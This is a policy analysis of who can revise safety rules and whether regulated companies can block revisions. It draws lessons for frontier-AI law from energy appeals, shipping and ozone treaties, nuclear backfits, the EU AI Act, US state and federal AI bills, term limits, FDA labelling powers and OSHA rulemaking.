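There is no clear sign that British energy investment suffered after companies lost their veto in 2011, as it should have if they needed one before they would invest. That year, DECC cited an Ofgem estimate that network companies would need to invest £32 billion by 2020. Ashurst, a law firm, reports that Ofgem approved £28.1 billion of upfront investment funding in its latest price controls, as part of a possible £90 billion over five years.

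However, we can't infer the reform's effect from these figures. They cover different periods and describe planned or necessary spending. Britain also needed new cables for wind farms regardless of its appeal rules, and Ofgem lets the companies recover approved costs from customers. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without a veto, but the 2011 reform removed the veto from the whole industry at once.

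The evidence on the cost of capital, meaning the return that lenders and shareholders demand, is also thin. DECC predicted that a growing body of appeal rulings would make regulation more stable and might reduce that cost, but some companies it consulted expected more uncertainty. Freshfields' *System re-boot* reports that, after the 2021 rulings, investors worried that their right of appeal was weaker than they had thought. They evidently valued the right, but that doesn't show they demanded a higher return when it looked weaker. The safest conclusion is that large investments have continued without a veto, at least where the regulator also promises a return.

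### Treating silence as agreement

Shipping regulators have instead had to deal with governments that don't respond at all. The International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, administers the main treaty on ship safety, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Under the 1960 version, an amendment could take effect only if two thirds of the member states accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none ever took effect because too few states sent in their acceptances.

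The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect unless enough parties object by a deadline. For most of the technical rules, the agency's safety committee can adopt a change by a two-thirds vote. The parties then have a fixed period to object, normally two years and never less than one. The change fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the period ends, except for the parties that objected.

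Britain's old 20% rule worked similarly, since a company that said nothing didn't count as an objector. Both rules also gave larger objectors more weight. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage, so with support from a few others they could stop an amendment that nearly every other country wanted. Tacit acceptance therefore prevents a change from failing through neglect, but it doesn't help much against organised opposition.

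That is a serious weakness for frontier AI, where the few companies have similar interests. With six licensed developers and a 20% threshold, any two could block a change. Raising the threshold to half would only increase that number to three. And if each objector could exempt itself, as states can under SOLAS, the developer with the most dangerous model could opt out.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, doesn't let parties opt out of "adjustments", which change the timetable for phasing out a chemical the treaty already covers. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the treaty's depositary notifies the parties.

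The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. An adjustment in 1990 turned this into a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the deadline to 1996. The parties have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, though a country that knows it can lose a vote has more reason to compromise.

The parties agreed in advance to accept stricter limits on listed chemicals, but this power does not let them add new ones. Adding a chemical requires a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A country can also withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice. An AI law that followed this pattern would have the same gap as a reopener clause. A regulator could raise the pass mark on an existing biological weapons test but could not add a test for an unlisted hazard.

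### The nuclear backfit rule

Another substitute for consent is to make the regulator prove that a change is worthwhile. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for backfits, which are new requirements that would alter an existing plant's equipment, design or operating procedures. Plant owners have no veto, because the Atomic Energy Act makes every licence subject to later changes in the rules. But under a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.109, whose established form predates the changes to nuclear rules that President Trump ordered in 2025, the commission must normally show two things:

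- The change would substantially increase the protection of public health and safety, or of national security.
- That increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

A $10 million safety system might halve a reactor's yearly chance of a severe accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. If an accident would do $100 billion of damage and the reactor will run for another 30 years, the system would prevent about $15 million of expected damage, before discounting future harm, so it would pass the cost test. But if the original chance was 1 in a million, halving it would prevent only $1.5 million, and the system would fail. Nobody can measure such small probabilities directly, so the decision may depend on which engineer's estimate the commission believes.

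The cost test doesn't apply when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or when the commission is redefining what counts as adequate. In those cases the commission must require the change whatever it costs. The same applies when a plant is failing to meet its existing obligations, though the commission then has some discretion over enforcement. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) because the wording might have let the commission consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The commission rewrote the rule the next year.

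After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the commission used the exception to order every US plant to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling. Its staff also wanted 31 reactors to install filters that would trap radioactive material if operators had to vent gas in an accident. The measurable benefits didn't cover the cost, so the staff relied partly on benefits they couldn't quantify. The commission declined to order the filters in 2013 and dropped the idea in 2015. It may have been right, but the case shows how hard it is to justify a precaution against a rare accident under a cost test.

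An AI regulator would find it even harder. Nuclear engineers have decades of operating records and can study how pumps and valves fail, but there is little data on how often an AI model would help someone cause a catastrophe. A strict burden of proof would also reward the developer for withholding evidence. The exception for adequate protection reduces this problem only if the regulator can use it on reasonable evidence of danger, without first proving how likely a disaster is.

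### When an appeal becomes a veto

An appeal can work as a veto if it suspends the change, because the company then profits from appealing even when it expects to lose. If a new condition costs a company £2 million a month, an appeal that suspends it for seven months saves the company £14 million. DECC estimated that appealing would cost a company about £300,000, and that all the participants together would spend about £1.5 million. Even if the company had to pay the full £1.5 million, it would still gain £12.5 million.

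If the new condition isn't suspended, a company only loses money by bringing a hopeless appeal, but a weak appeal may still be worth bringing. If the condition would last five years, 53 months remain after a seven-month appeal, and winning would save the company £106 million. A 2% chance of that is worth about £2.1 million, more than the £1.5 million the appeal would cost. So the British rule won't deter every weak appeal, but the public benefits from the new condition while the CMA hears the appeal.

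Some suspensions are reasonable, since a company may otherwise have to scrap equipment for a rule that turns out to be mistaken. But almost any serious safety rule imposes significant costs, so under the British test the public is protected mainly by the balance of convenience. If the change addresses a safety hazard, the appeal body has to count the risk to the public during the appeal as well as the company's costs. A disaster during that time can't be reversed, while the company can recover lost revenue later through higher prices.

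The scope of the appeal matters too. The CMA doesn't decide the whole matter afresh in energy cases, but water companies can ask for that when they reject a price control. Five did so after Ofwat's decision of December 2024. The CMA took until March 2026 to decide, and it rejected 83% of the increases the companies had asked for, according to its *Final decision on disputed price controls for 5 water companies*. The companies still got some extra money, so they had reason to try. If AI developers could get a new decision on every safety test, the appeal body would become the real regulator, probably with fewer AI experts.

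Requiring the developer to identify a specific error avoids this, provided the error must be serious. Experts can nearly always suggest a way to improve a test for dangerous capabilities. Under the High Court's reading, a developer would need an alternative that was materially better, which is a sensible standard if the appeal body ignores small technical advantages. The appeal body should also exclude evidence that the developer could have given the regulator earlier. Otherwise a developer could stay quiet during the consultation and produce its best data only on appeal.

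Deadlines limit the damage from a mistaken suspension, but if reviews are quarterly, a seven-month appeal against one revision could still be running when the next two are due. Those two could go ahead if the first revision stayed in force, but if it were suspended, the regulator might not know which version it was revising.

If a successful appeal cancels a rule change, the old rule returns. If the old rule relied on a saturated test, the developer gets most of what a veto would have given it. The appeal body can avoid this by sending the decision back to the regulator with directions and keeping the new rule in place until the regulator has corrected it.

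If only companies can appeal, a regulator that wants to avoid appeals will make its rules too lenient. British law reduces this bias by giving others a right of appeal. In a 2015 appeal, British Gas, which pays network companies to carry its energy, argued that Ofgem had let them charge too much, and it won on one ground. Citizens Advice, a consumer body, can also appeal, although in 2021, 2023 and 2026 it only intervened in companies' appeals. An AI law could give the same right to a body that represents the people a model might harm. That body would need enough money and technical help to use the right, because the developers would have plenty of both.

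## Who can revise AI safety rules today, and under the main proposals

The European Commission can change the threshold that brings a model under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose AI even if every developer objects, while California lets large developers rewrite their own safety frameworks over the state's objections. Most other laws and proposals combine the two approaches, so a developer may have no vote on one part of a rule and full control over another.

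### How the EU can move its threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Article 51 lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for this group, or add indicators such as benchmarks, through a delegated act, which is a rule the Commission makes under a power lent to it by the EU's legislature. Article 97 sets out the steps:

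1. The Commission consults experts appointed by the member states.
2. It adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
4. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, so 361 of the 720 have to vote against the change. The Council needs a qualified majority to object. Members who abstain or stay away help the change pass, as governments that stay silent do under the shipping treaty. Developers have no vote at any stage. They can lobby and challenge the change in the EU's courts, but a case doesn't suspend the change unless the court orders it.

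The Commission can raise the threshold if too many harmless models cross it, or lower it if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing. Until it does, the existing threshold applies, but the Commission can also designate an individual model below it if that model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

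The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and the term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke the power early, which would freeze the threshold at its current level until the EU passed a new law. A company could therefore prevent all future changes by winning one vote, but it would have to persuade a majority of Parliament or most EU governments.

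Delegated acts can change only the non-essential parts of a law. The Commission couldn't use one to require a licence before release, for example, or to raise the maximum fine. Either change would take new legislation, which the Commission must propose and Parliament and the Council must approve, as they did in 2026 when they postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

### European standards and the code of practice

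Developers have more influence over technical details such as which test to run, because the Act leaves these largely to harmonised standards. Under Article 40, the law presumes that a developer who follows one of these standards has met the duties it covers.

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write most of the standards at the Commission's request. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. Committees of experts draft the text, and many of those experts work for companies with a stake in the result. The national bodies then vote on the draft. Since a 2022 reform, no one else can vote on standards the Commission has requested, so a company's engineers can shape a draft but can't vote on it directly. If the standard passes, the Commission checks it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect.

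National bodies could still vote down a revision, or the committee could take years to finish one. Article 41 therefore gives the Commission a backstop power to write "common specifications" itself, after consulting a forum that includes industry, academics and campaigners. A committee of member states can block its draft. The Commission must first have asked for a standard, and one of these things must have happened:

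- No standards organisation accepted the request.
- The standard was late.
- The standard didn't deal adequately with fundamental rights.
- The standard didn't match the request.

There must also be no published standard that covers the same requirement, and no prospect of one within a reasonable time. The Commission can therefore fill in for a missing standard more easily than it can replace an outdated one. Suppose CEN publishes a test for biological weapons risk in 2027, and by 2028 every new model passes it. The Commission would have to request a revision and withdraw the reference to the old test before it could impose its own. The SEC faces no such condition when it amends FINRA's rules.

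CEN and CENELEC have worked mainly on standards for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, so frontier developers rely on a code of practice. Under Article 56, the Commission's AI Office invited developers to help draw it up. Independent experts led the drafting, and developers, researchers and campaigners commented on each version. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Developers that don't sign must still show the Commission by other means that they meet their duties under the Act. Threatening to leave the code therefore gives a developer much less leverage than threatening to leave a purely voluntary scheme.

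The AI Office can encourage the participants to update the code. If the Office finds the code inadequate, the Commission may replace it with binding common rules, again subject to a committee of member states. The Commission is not obliged to do so, and the Act's general duties apply in the meantime.

Companies also keep a good deal of control within the code, because each signatory sets its own acceptable level of risk in a framework that it updates itself. But the Commission can find that a framework falls short of the Act's duties, even if the company disagrees.

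### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives officials much less power over the content of a framework. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework and follow it, but the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what they disclose, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

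A company must review its framework every year, which the law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes as a duty to update it. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It doesn't have to consult anyone first, and nobody can block the change.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model that scores above 20% on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and its new model scores 25%. The developer could raise the limit to 30%, release the model, and publish its reasons a few weeks later. The state could fine the developer for breaking its framework or lying about it, but not for choosing a weaker one. Publication has some value because customers, journalists and employees can compare the two versions and judge the explanation. How much this deters the developer depends on how much it cares about their reaction.

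The state has more control over which companies the law covers, though the Legislature makes the decision. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the California Department of Technology must assess every year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer need updating. The factors it considers include whether outsiders could verify that a definition applies, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department takes public comments and must send its first recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027.

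The existing definitions apply until the Legislature changes them. *California SB 53* (2025) says in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". If the department found such a model, it could make an urgent recommendation, but it couldn't require the developer to publish a framework.

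New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, puts a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services in charge and lets it make rules, but only the legislature can change the core duties, because they are in the statute. Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, requires outside audits. Early versions of the California and New York laws also required the use of outside evaluators, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. An auditor can expose a company that breaks its framework but has no power to rewrite the framework.

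Two other California bills dealt with outside checks on AI developers. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and withdraw approval if new technology made a body's methods obsolete. AB 1405, from the same year, would have created a register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, but it set no safety standards for developers and so had no procedure for revising them.

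State legislatures can amend their own laws without developers' consent, but the federal government may interfere. CSIS notes that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could go further and override those laws, as several federal proposals would.

### The FRONTIER Act's one-way threshold

Federal testing of frontier models now depends largely on agreements with the companies. CSIS reports that CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release. An executive order in June 2026 kept this kind of access voluntary, so a company can veto changes to the testing arrangements by refusing new terms. The government has other powers, and in the same month it used an export control directive to stop people who aren't US citizens from using two Anthropic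 models.

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this with binding rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours.

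Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days of enactment, review them at least once a year, and update them as needed. Each change would have to go through the usual federal rulemaking process. Developers could comment and later sue, but they couldn't stop a change by withholding consent. The old minimum would apply until the new one took effect.

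Above that minimum, the bill works much like California's law. A large developer would review its own framework every year and could change it alone. It would have 30 days after a material change to publish a justification. The Under Secretary would decide by regulation which changes count as material. This power is useful because a company might otherwise describe a serious weakening as a minor edit.

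The rules on coverage are more one-sided because the Under Secretary could "increase" the bill's thresholds but not reduce them. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and revenue and spending thresholds determine which developers face extra duties. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would consider whether an increase was warranted. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

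A sensible reason to allow increases is that a fixed threshold covers more developers every year, including some whose models pose little danger. A power to lower the threshold might also worry small companies, because an official could keep extending the law to new businesses without asking Congress.

But training methods also improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to reach this year, and better methods halve that next year. A model with the same capability would then need only 6 × 10²⁵ operations and would fall outside the law. Even if the Under Secretary foresaw this, only Congress could fix it, by passing an amendment. Until then, the bill's emergency powers wouldn't normally apply either, because they cover only frontier models and models derived from one already under an order.

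A state might not be able to fill the gap either. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on any AI developer concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. But it defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so a state could argue that the ban doesn't cover smaller models, and the courts would have to decide.

ARI's blueprint would let the regulator tighten standards but not lower the protection they give. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an official could narrow the law's coverage by regulation, but only Congress could widen it.

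### Private verifiers and emergency orders

The bill would also require "very large" developers to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation to check whether their frameworks are good enough. A developer is "very large" if it has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to the verifier's judgment.

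Verifiers could update their tests without waiting for a new regulation. To get a licence, a verifier would have to explain how its methods would keep pace with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding those methods obsolete. This addresses a weakness in Ball's plan for private regulators, under which a body could probably keep using last year's saturated tests without losing its licence. The Under Secretary would still have to notice the problem and be willing to close down a verifier over it.

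Smaller companies above the $1 billion spending threshold would face an easier check. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* points out that their required audit would cover only whether they followed their own framework. A company that weakened its framework to the federal minimum could still pass, so keeping that minimum up to date matters a great deal for these companies.

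The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict a particular model without changing any standard. If the model appears to present an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold one and decide. Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. They can review a final order, but filing a case doesn't automatically suspend it.

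These deadlines put pressure on the government too. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, only five days remain to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. If the Secretary doesn't issue one in time, the developer can resume the activity, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order against it unless the facts have materially changed. ARI would instead keep a disputed model on hold until the company and the government settle their disagreement.

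None of this will work well without a capable office to run it. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts, while the FRONTIER Act offers the new Under Secretary neither. The bill lets the office charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. An understaffed office might complete its yearly review by changing nothing, which would suit a developer that wanted no change.

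The law would also have no expiry date, since none of the nine sections described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) is a sunset clause. If Congress did nothing, the thresholds would stay the same or rise.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic and OpenAI each published plans for federal law in June 2026. Both accept that the rules will need updating, but neither fully explains who should do it.

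Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, wants a government agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers, with input from industry, academia, government and civil society. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agency could change the criteria for coverage itself or would have to ask Congress. It suggests that agency rulemaking could "potentially" help keep the guidance current, provided there were safeguards against too much discretion. It expects the list of covered risks to change over time but gives no procedure for changing it. Companies would describe their own process for modifying their safety frameworks.

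The plan offers lawmakers several ways to block dangerous models. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, or if the company or its outside evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of a model's risk. An outdated test would then be a serious problem, because the agency might see that the test had stopped working and still have to wait for someone else to find the danger. The choice of evaluator would matter too, and Anthropic warns that companies may shop around for a lenient one. It suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

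Anthropic's later draft bill narrows some of these choices. The June plan listed automated AI research among the main risks, but the bill would let a judge block a model over three hazards that don't include it. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the bill would also bar federal agencies other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model. The draft is still private, and the firm's summary mentions no procedure for revising these limits.

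When the government and a developer disagree, the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft bill lets the developer carry on until a judge rules against it. Anthropic's June plan had suggested a compromise for imminent dangers that would let the agency impose a temporary restriction, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

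OpenAI would give the government less power to stop a release. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but not approve or block the release. Developers would publish the findings and explain how they responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

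Suppose the deadline is 30 days, and on day 20 CAISI discovers that its main test no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones. It could finish the evaluation with a test it knows is useless, or start again and miss the deadline. Either way, the developer could release the model. OpenAI's reason for the deadline is fair, since a slow agency could otherwise hold up every new model. But a deadline with an automatic release also means developers benefit if the agency stays small.

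OpenAI says policymakers should create institutions that can "update standards over time", but it doesn't set out a procedure. In a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) criticised OpenAI's plan for this omission. She argued that an agency revising binding requirements has to take public comments, give reasons for each change and keep some distance from the companies it regulates. She also pointed out that CAISI would develop its evaluation methods together with the firms it was measuring. This would give developers some influence over each new test, even without a formal vote.

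Both companies would let federal law override some state laws. OpenAI wants a single national framework for frontier safety, while Anthropic would allow the override only if the federal rules were at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in its own plan. Khan warned that if Congress overrode state laws before CAISI's methods were ready, the state rules would be gone before the federal ones worked.

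### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate binding safety and security rules for frontier AI companies. One of six proposed duties is to "respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). This duty is unusually direct, since companies would know from the start that their obligations would change.

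"Respond to" could mean that a company would have to comply with each new standard by a fixed date, or only that it would have to explain what it intended to do about it. The government hasn't published draft legislation. It said in its announcement that a new regulator would enforce the rules with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. It didn't say who would write the updates, whom they would have to consult, or whether companies could appeal.

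| Regime or proposal | Who can change the rule | Who must be consulted | Who can block a change | What applies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU computing threshold | Commission | Member states' experts | Parliament or Council | The old threshold, though the Commission can designate individual models |
| EU harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC, with a limited Commission backstop | Interested groups, through the standards bodies | National standards bodies, or the Commission by not publishing | The Act's duties, which developers can meet in other ways |
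| California, a company's framework | The company | Nobody | Nobody | The company's existing framework |
| California, who is covered | Legislature | The Department of Technology takes comments before advising | Legislature, by not acting, or the governor's veto | The old definitions |
| FRONTIER Act, minimum requirements | Under Secretary | The public | Congress or the courts | The old minimum, plus emergency orders |
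| FRONTIER Act, computing threshold | Under Secretary to raise it, Congress to lower it | The public, for an increase | Congress or the courts | The old threshold |
| Anthropic's June plan | Not settled; an agency reviews coverage yearly | Industry, academia, government and civil society | Not settled | Existing criteria |
| OpenAI's plan | No procedure given | No procedure given | No procedure given | Developers decide on release |
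| Australia's plan | Not yet announced | Not yet announced | Not yet announced | No binding rules under the plan until it becomes law |

### The incoming Congress

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. That makes binding federal standards more likely, but most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto them. According to the National Law Review, many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

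Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published six principles for AI safety. They include enforceable standards developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. The principles are not a bill, and the National Law Review's summary of them doesn't describe how NIST would revise a standard. If each new version of a NIST standard became binding automatically, NIST's staff would effectively control the rules. If another agency had to adopt each version by regulation, developers and the public would get another chance to object, but the old standard would stay in force longer.

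Other proposals would change which rules apply while the government prepares its own. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a safety agency. The pause would give developers a strong reason to want the agency set up quickly. Under most other proposals, they could continue development while Congress debates.

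Federal law also looks less likely to override the states. The National Law Review predicts that Democrats will treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. A state could then tighten its own law even if the federal regulator did nothing, though developers might have to follow several sets of rules.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action since the bill was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. Unless it passes first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and could easily revise it to let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold as well as raise it.

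## Whether regulated parties block revision, with and without a formal veto

Mason expected a body with a veto to refuse changes that would restrain it, while supporters of required consent expect such a body to accept reasonable changes. American history offers some evidence, because state legislators, senators and drug companies have all held vetoes over rules that bound them. In each case, somebody bypassed the veto or removed it.

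### Term limits on state legislators

Term limits bar legislators from serving more than a set number of years, so they threaten the careers of those in office. In the 1990s, citizens in 24 states could put a new law or constitutional amendment to a vote by collecting enough signatures, a procedure called the initiative. In the other 26 states, a term limit needed the legislature's approval, so legislators could veto it.

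Polls at the time usually found that most Americans favored term limits. From 1990 to 2000, 20 of the 24 states that allowed ballot initiatives (83%) adopted term limits for state legislators. Of the other 26 states, only Louisiana did (4%).

The two groups of states differ in other ways. Many initiative states are in the West, where voters often already distrusted their legislatures. The way the limits passed suggests that legislators in initiative states were not more willing to accept them. Citizens' initiatives produced 19 of the 20, and Utah's legislature passed the other in 1994, partly to head off a stricter initiative. Legislatures in both groups hardly ever limited their own terms unless someone else could impose limits. The comparison can't rule out that voters in initiative states wanted limits more.

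Initiatives to impose term limits also failed sometimes. Mississippi's voters rejected them twice, and the Illinois supreme court kept a proposal off the ballot in 1994.

Six of the 21 states later lost their term limits. Courts in four states struck them down, usually because the sponsors had passed an ordinary law when they needed a constitutional amendment. The limits in Idaho and Utah were also ordinary laws, and legislators repealed them, though Idaho's voters narrowly approved the repeal afterwards. Where the limits are in the state constitution, legislators can't remove them without voters' approval. In 2022, North Dakota's voters added term limits to the state constitution and also barred the legislature from proposing changes to them.

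Members of Congress have kept their veto over limits on their own terms. By 1995, 23 states had limited the terms of their members of Congress, but the Supreme Court struck those limits down in *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* because states can't add to the qualifications in the US Constitution. The limits then required a constitutional amendment, and the House had rejected one two months earlier. A majority voted for it, 227 to 204, but it needed two thirds and fell 61 votes short. Some members may have voted for it because they knew it would fail.

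The comparison supports Mason's prediction about how legislators behave, but it doesn't show whether their refusal to adopt term limits did harm. Kurtz, Cain and Niemi (2007) concluded in *Institutional Change in American Politics* that term limits had weakened legislatures relative to governors, so the states without an initiative may have avoided a mistake because their legislators were protecting their jobs.

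### Direct election of senators

Until 1913 state legislatures chose US senators, and they sometimes failed to choose anyone. Delaware had no senators between 1901 and 1903. The House of Representatives approved a constitutional amendment for direct elections five times between 1893 and 1902, once by 185 votes to 11. The Senate never brought any of these proposals to a vote, so senators in effect vetoed a change to how they were chosen.

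Some states worked around the senators. In Oregon, candidates for the state legislature could promise to support whichever Senate candidate won a popular vote. Enough kept the promise in 1909 that a Republican legislature elected a Democrat to the Senate. By 1912 as many as 29 states were using party primaries or a popular vote to guide their legislatures, and senators from those states had less reason to fear direct elections.

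States also applied to Congress for a constitutional convention, and by most counts they were only a few short of the required two thirds. A convention might have proposed other changes too, so senators had a reason to write the amendment themselves.

When the Senate finally voted in February 1911, the amendment got 54 votes to 33, four short of the two thirds it needed. The Senate passed it in June by 64 to 24, after a newly elected Congress took office. The two chambers then disagreed for most of a year over whether Congress should keep its power to regulate Senate elections. Many Southern members opposed keeping it because Congress might use it to protect Black voters. The House accepted the Senate's version in May 1912, and the states ratified the amendment in April 1913.

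The veto therefore delayed the amendment by about 19 years. With only one case, it's hard to say whether the primaries, the threat of a convention or a series of bribery scandals did most to end the delay. All three gave senators less to gain by refusing. Supporters of direct elections had to wait for that change because their only way around the Senate was a convention.

### Drug warnings before and after 2007

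Drug regulation is closer to AI safety, because a company may learn that a product is dangerous after the regulator has approved it. Before 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) couldn't require a manufacturer to change the label of a drug already on sale, even when new evidence of harm appeared. The FDA had to negotiate the wording with the company, according to the National Academies' *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012). It could threaten to withdraw approval, but that would have taken the drug from patients who needed it.

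The best-known case is Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. In a trial of about 8,000 patients that finished in 2000, 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. In February 2001 the FDA's outside advisers said doctors should know about this result. A revised label for Vioxx appeared in April 2002, 14 months later. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

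Not all of those 14 months were Merck's doing, since the FDA was also reviewing the evidence. But some lawmakers blamed the negotiations, according to the law firm Sills Cummis (2007), and Congress gave the FDA a new power in 2007. As the FDA's *Safety Labeling Change Orders* page explains, the agency can now require a change when new safety information appears. The law sets a timetable:

1. The FDA notifies the company of the new information.
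2. The company has 30 days to propose a new label or explain why it thinks no change is needed.
3. If the FDA isn't satisfied, the two sides have 30 days to discuss the matter, unless the FDA allows more.
4. The FDA then has 15 days to order a change.
5. The company has 15 days to submit the new label, or 5 days to appeal within the agency.

The FDA can shorten the timetable if public health requires it. A company can still object at the second step, but it has to give a reason and can't stop the change by refusing to agree.

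The data don't clearly show how much difference this made. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* studied how soon the FDA first took a safety action, such as a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public safety notice, for 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019. AJMC, a health care journal, reports that the first action came about 60% sooner for drugs approved after the law took effect, but the result wasn't statistically significant, with a range of uncertainty from 85% sooner to 7% later.

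Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. The study measures much more than the effect of the old veto, because the FDA never needed a company's consent to issue a public safety notice. The new power also covers older drugs, so a drug approved in 2003 could have received its first warning under either system. A better test would compare how long label negotiations took before and after 2007.

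The trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *FDAAA Safety Labeling Powers Are Invoked Selectively* (2010) that the FDA was choosing carefully when to use its new power to order safety labeling changes, but that companies had few options once it did. Companies may also have agreed to more changes because they knew the FDA could order them.

### Workplace safety standards without a veto

American employers have never had a veto over workplace safety standards, yet new standards take years to issue. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. According to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), they took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolding for construction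 workers, took 19 years.

On average, OSHA took 54 of those 93 months to go from publicly starting work to issuing a formal proposal, and the other 39 months went to hearings, comments and revisions. Standards finished in the 1990s averaged 118 months and those finished in the following decade averaged 91, so the process didn't simply get slower over time.

Experts and officials gave GAO three main explanations: extra procedures added by Congress and presidents, changes in OSHA's priorities, and courts that demanded strong evidence. None of these is quite obstruction by employers. OSHA has to show that each affected industry can afford the standard and has the technology to meet it, which takes a lot of work even if every employer cooperates.

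Employers can still make it harder for OSHA to find out what is feasible. OSHA needs to visit workplaces to learn this, but it generally does so outside its inspection powers, so it can go only where the employer lets it in. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it needed developers' permission to test the models it wanted to regulate.

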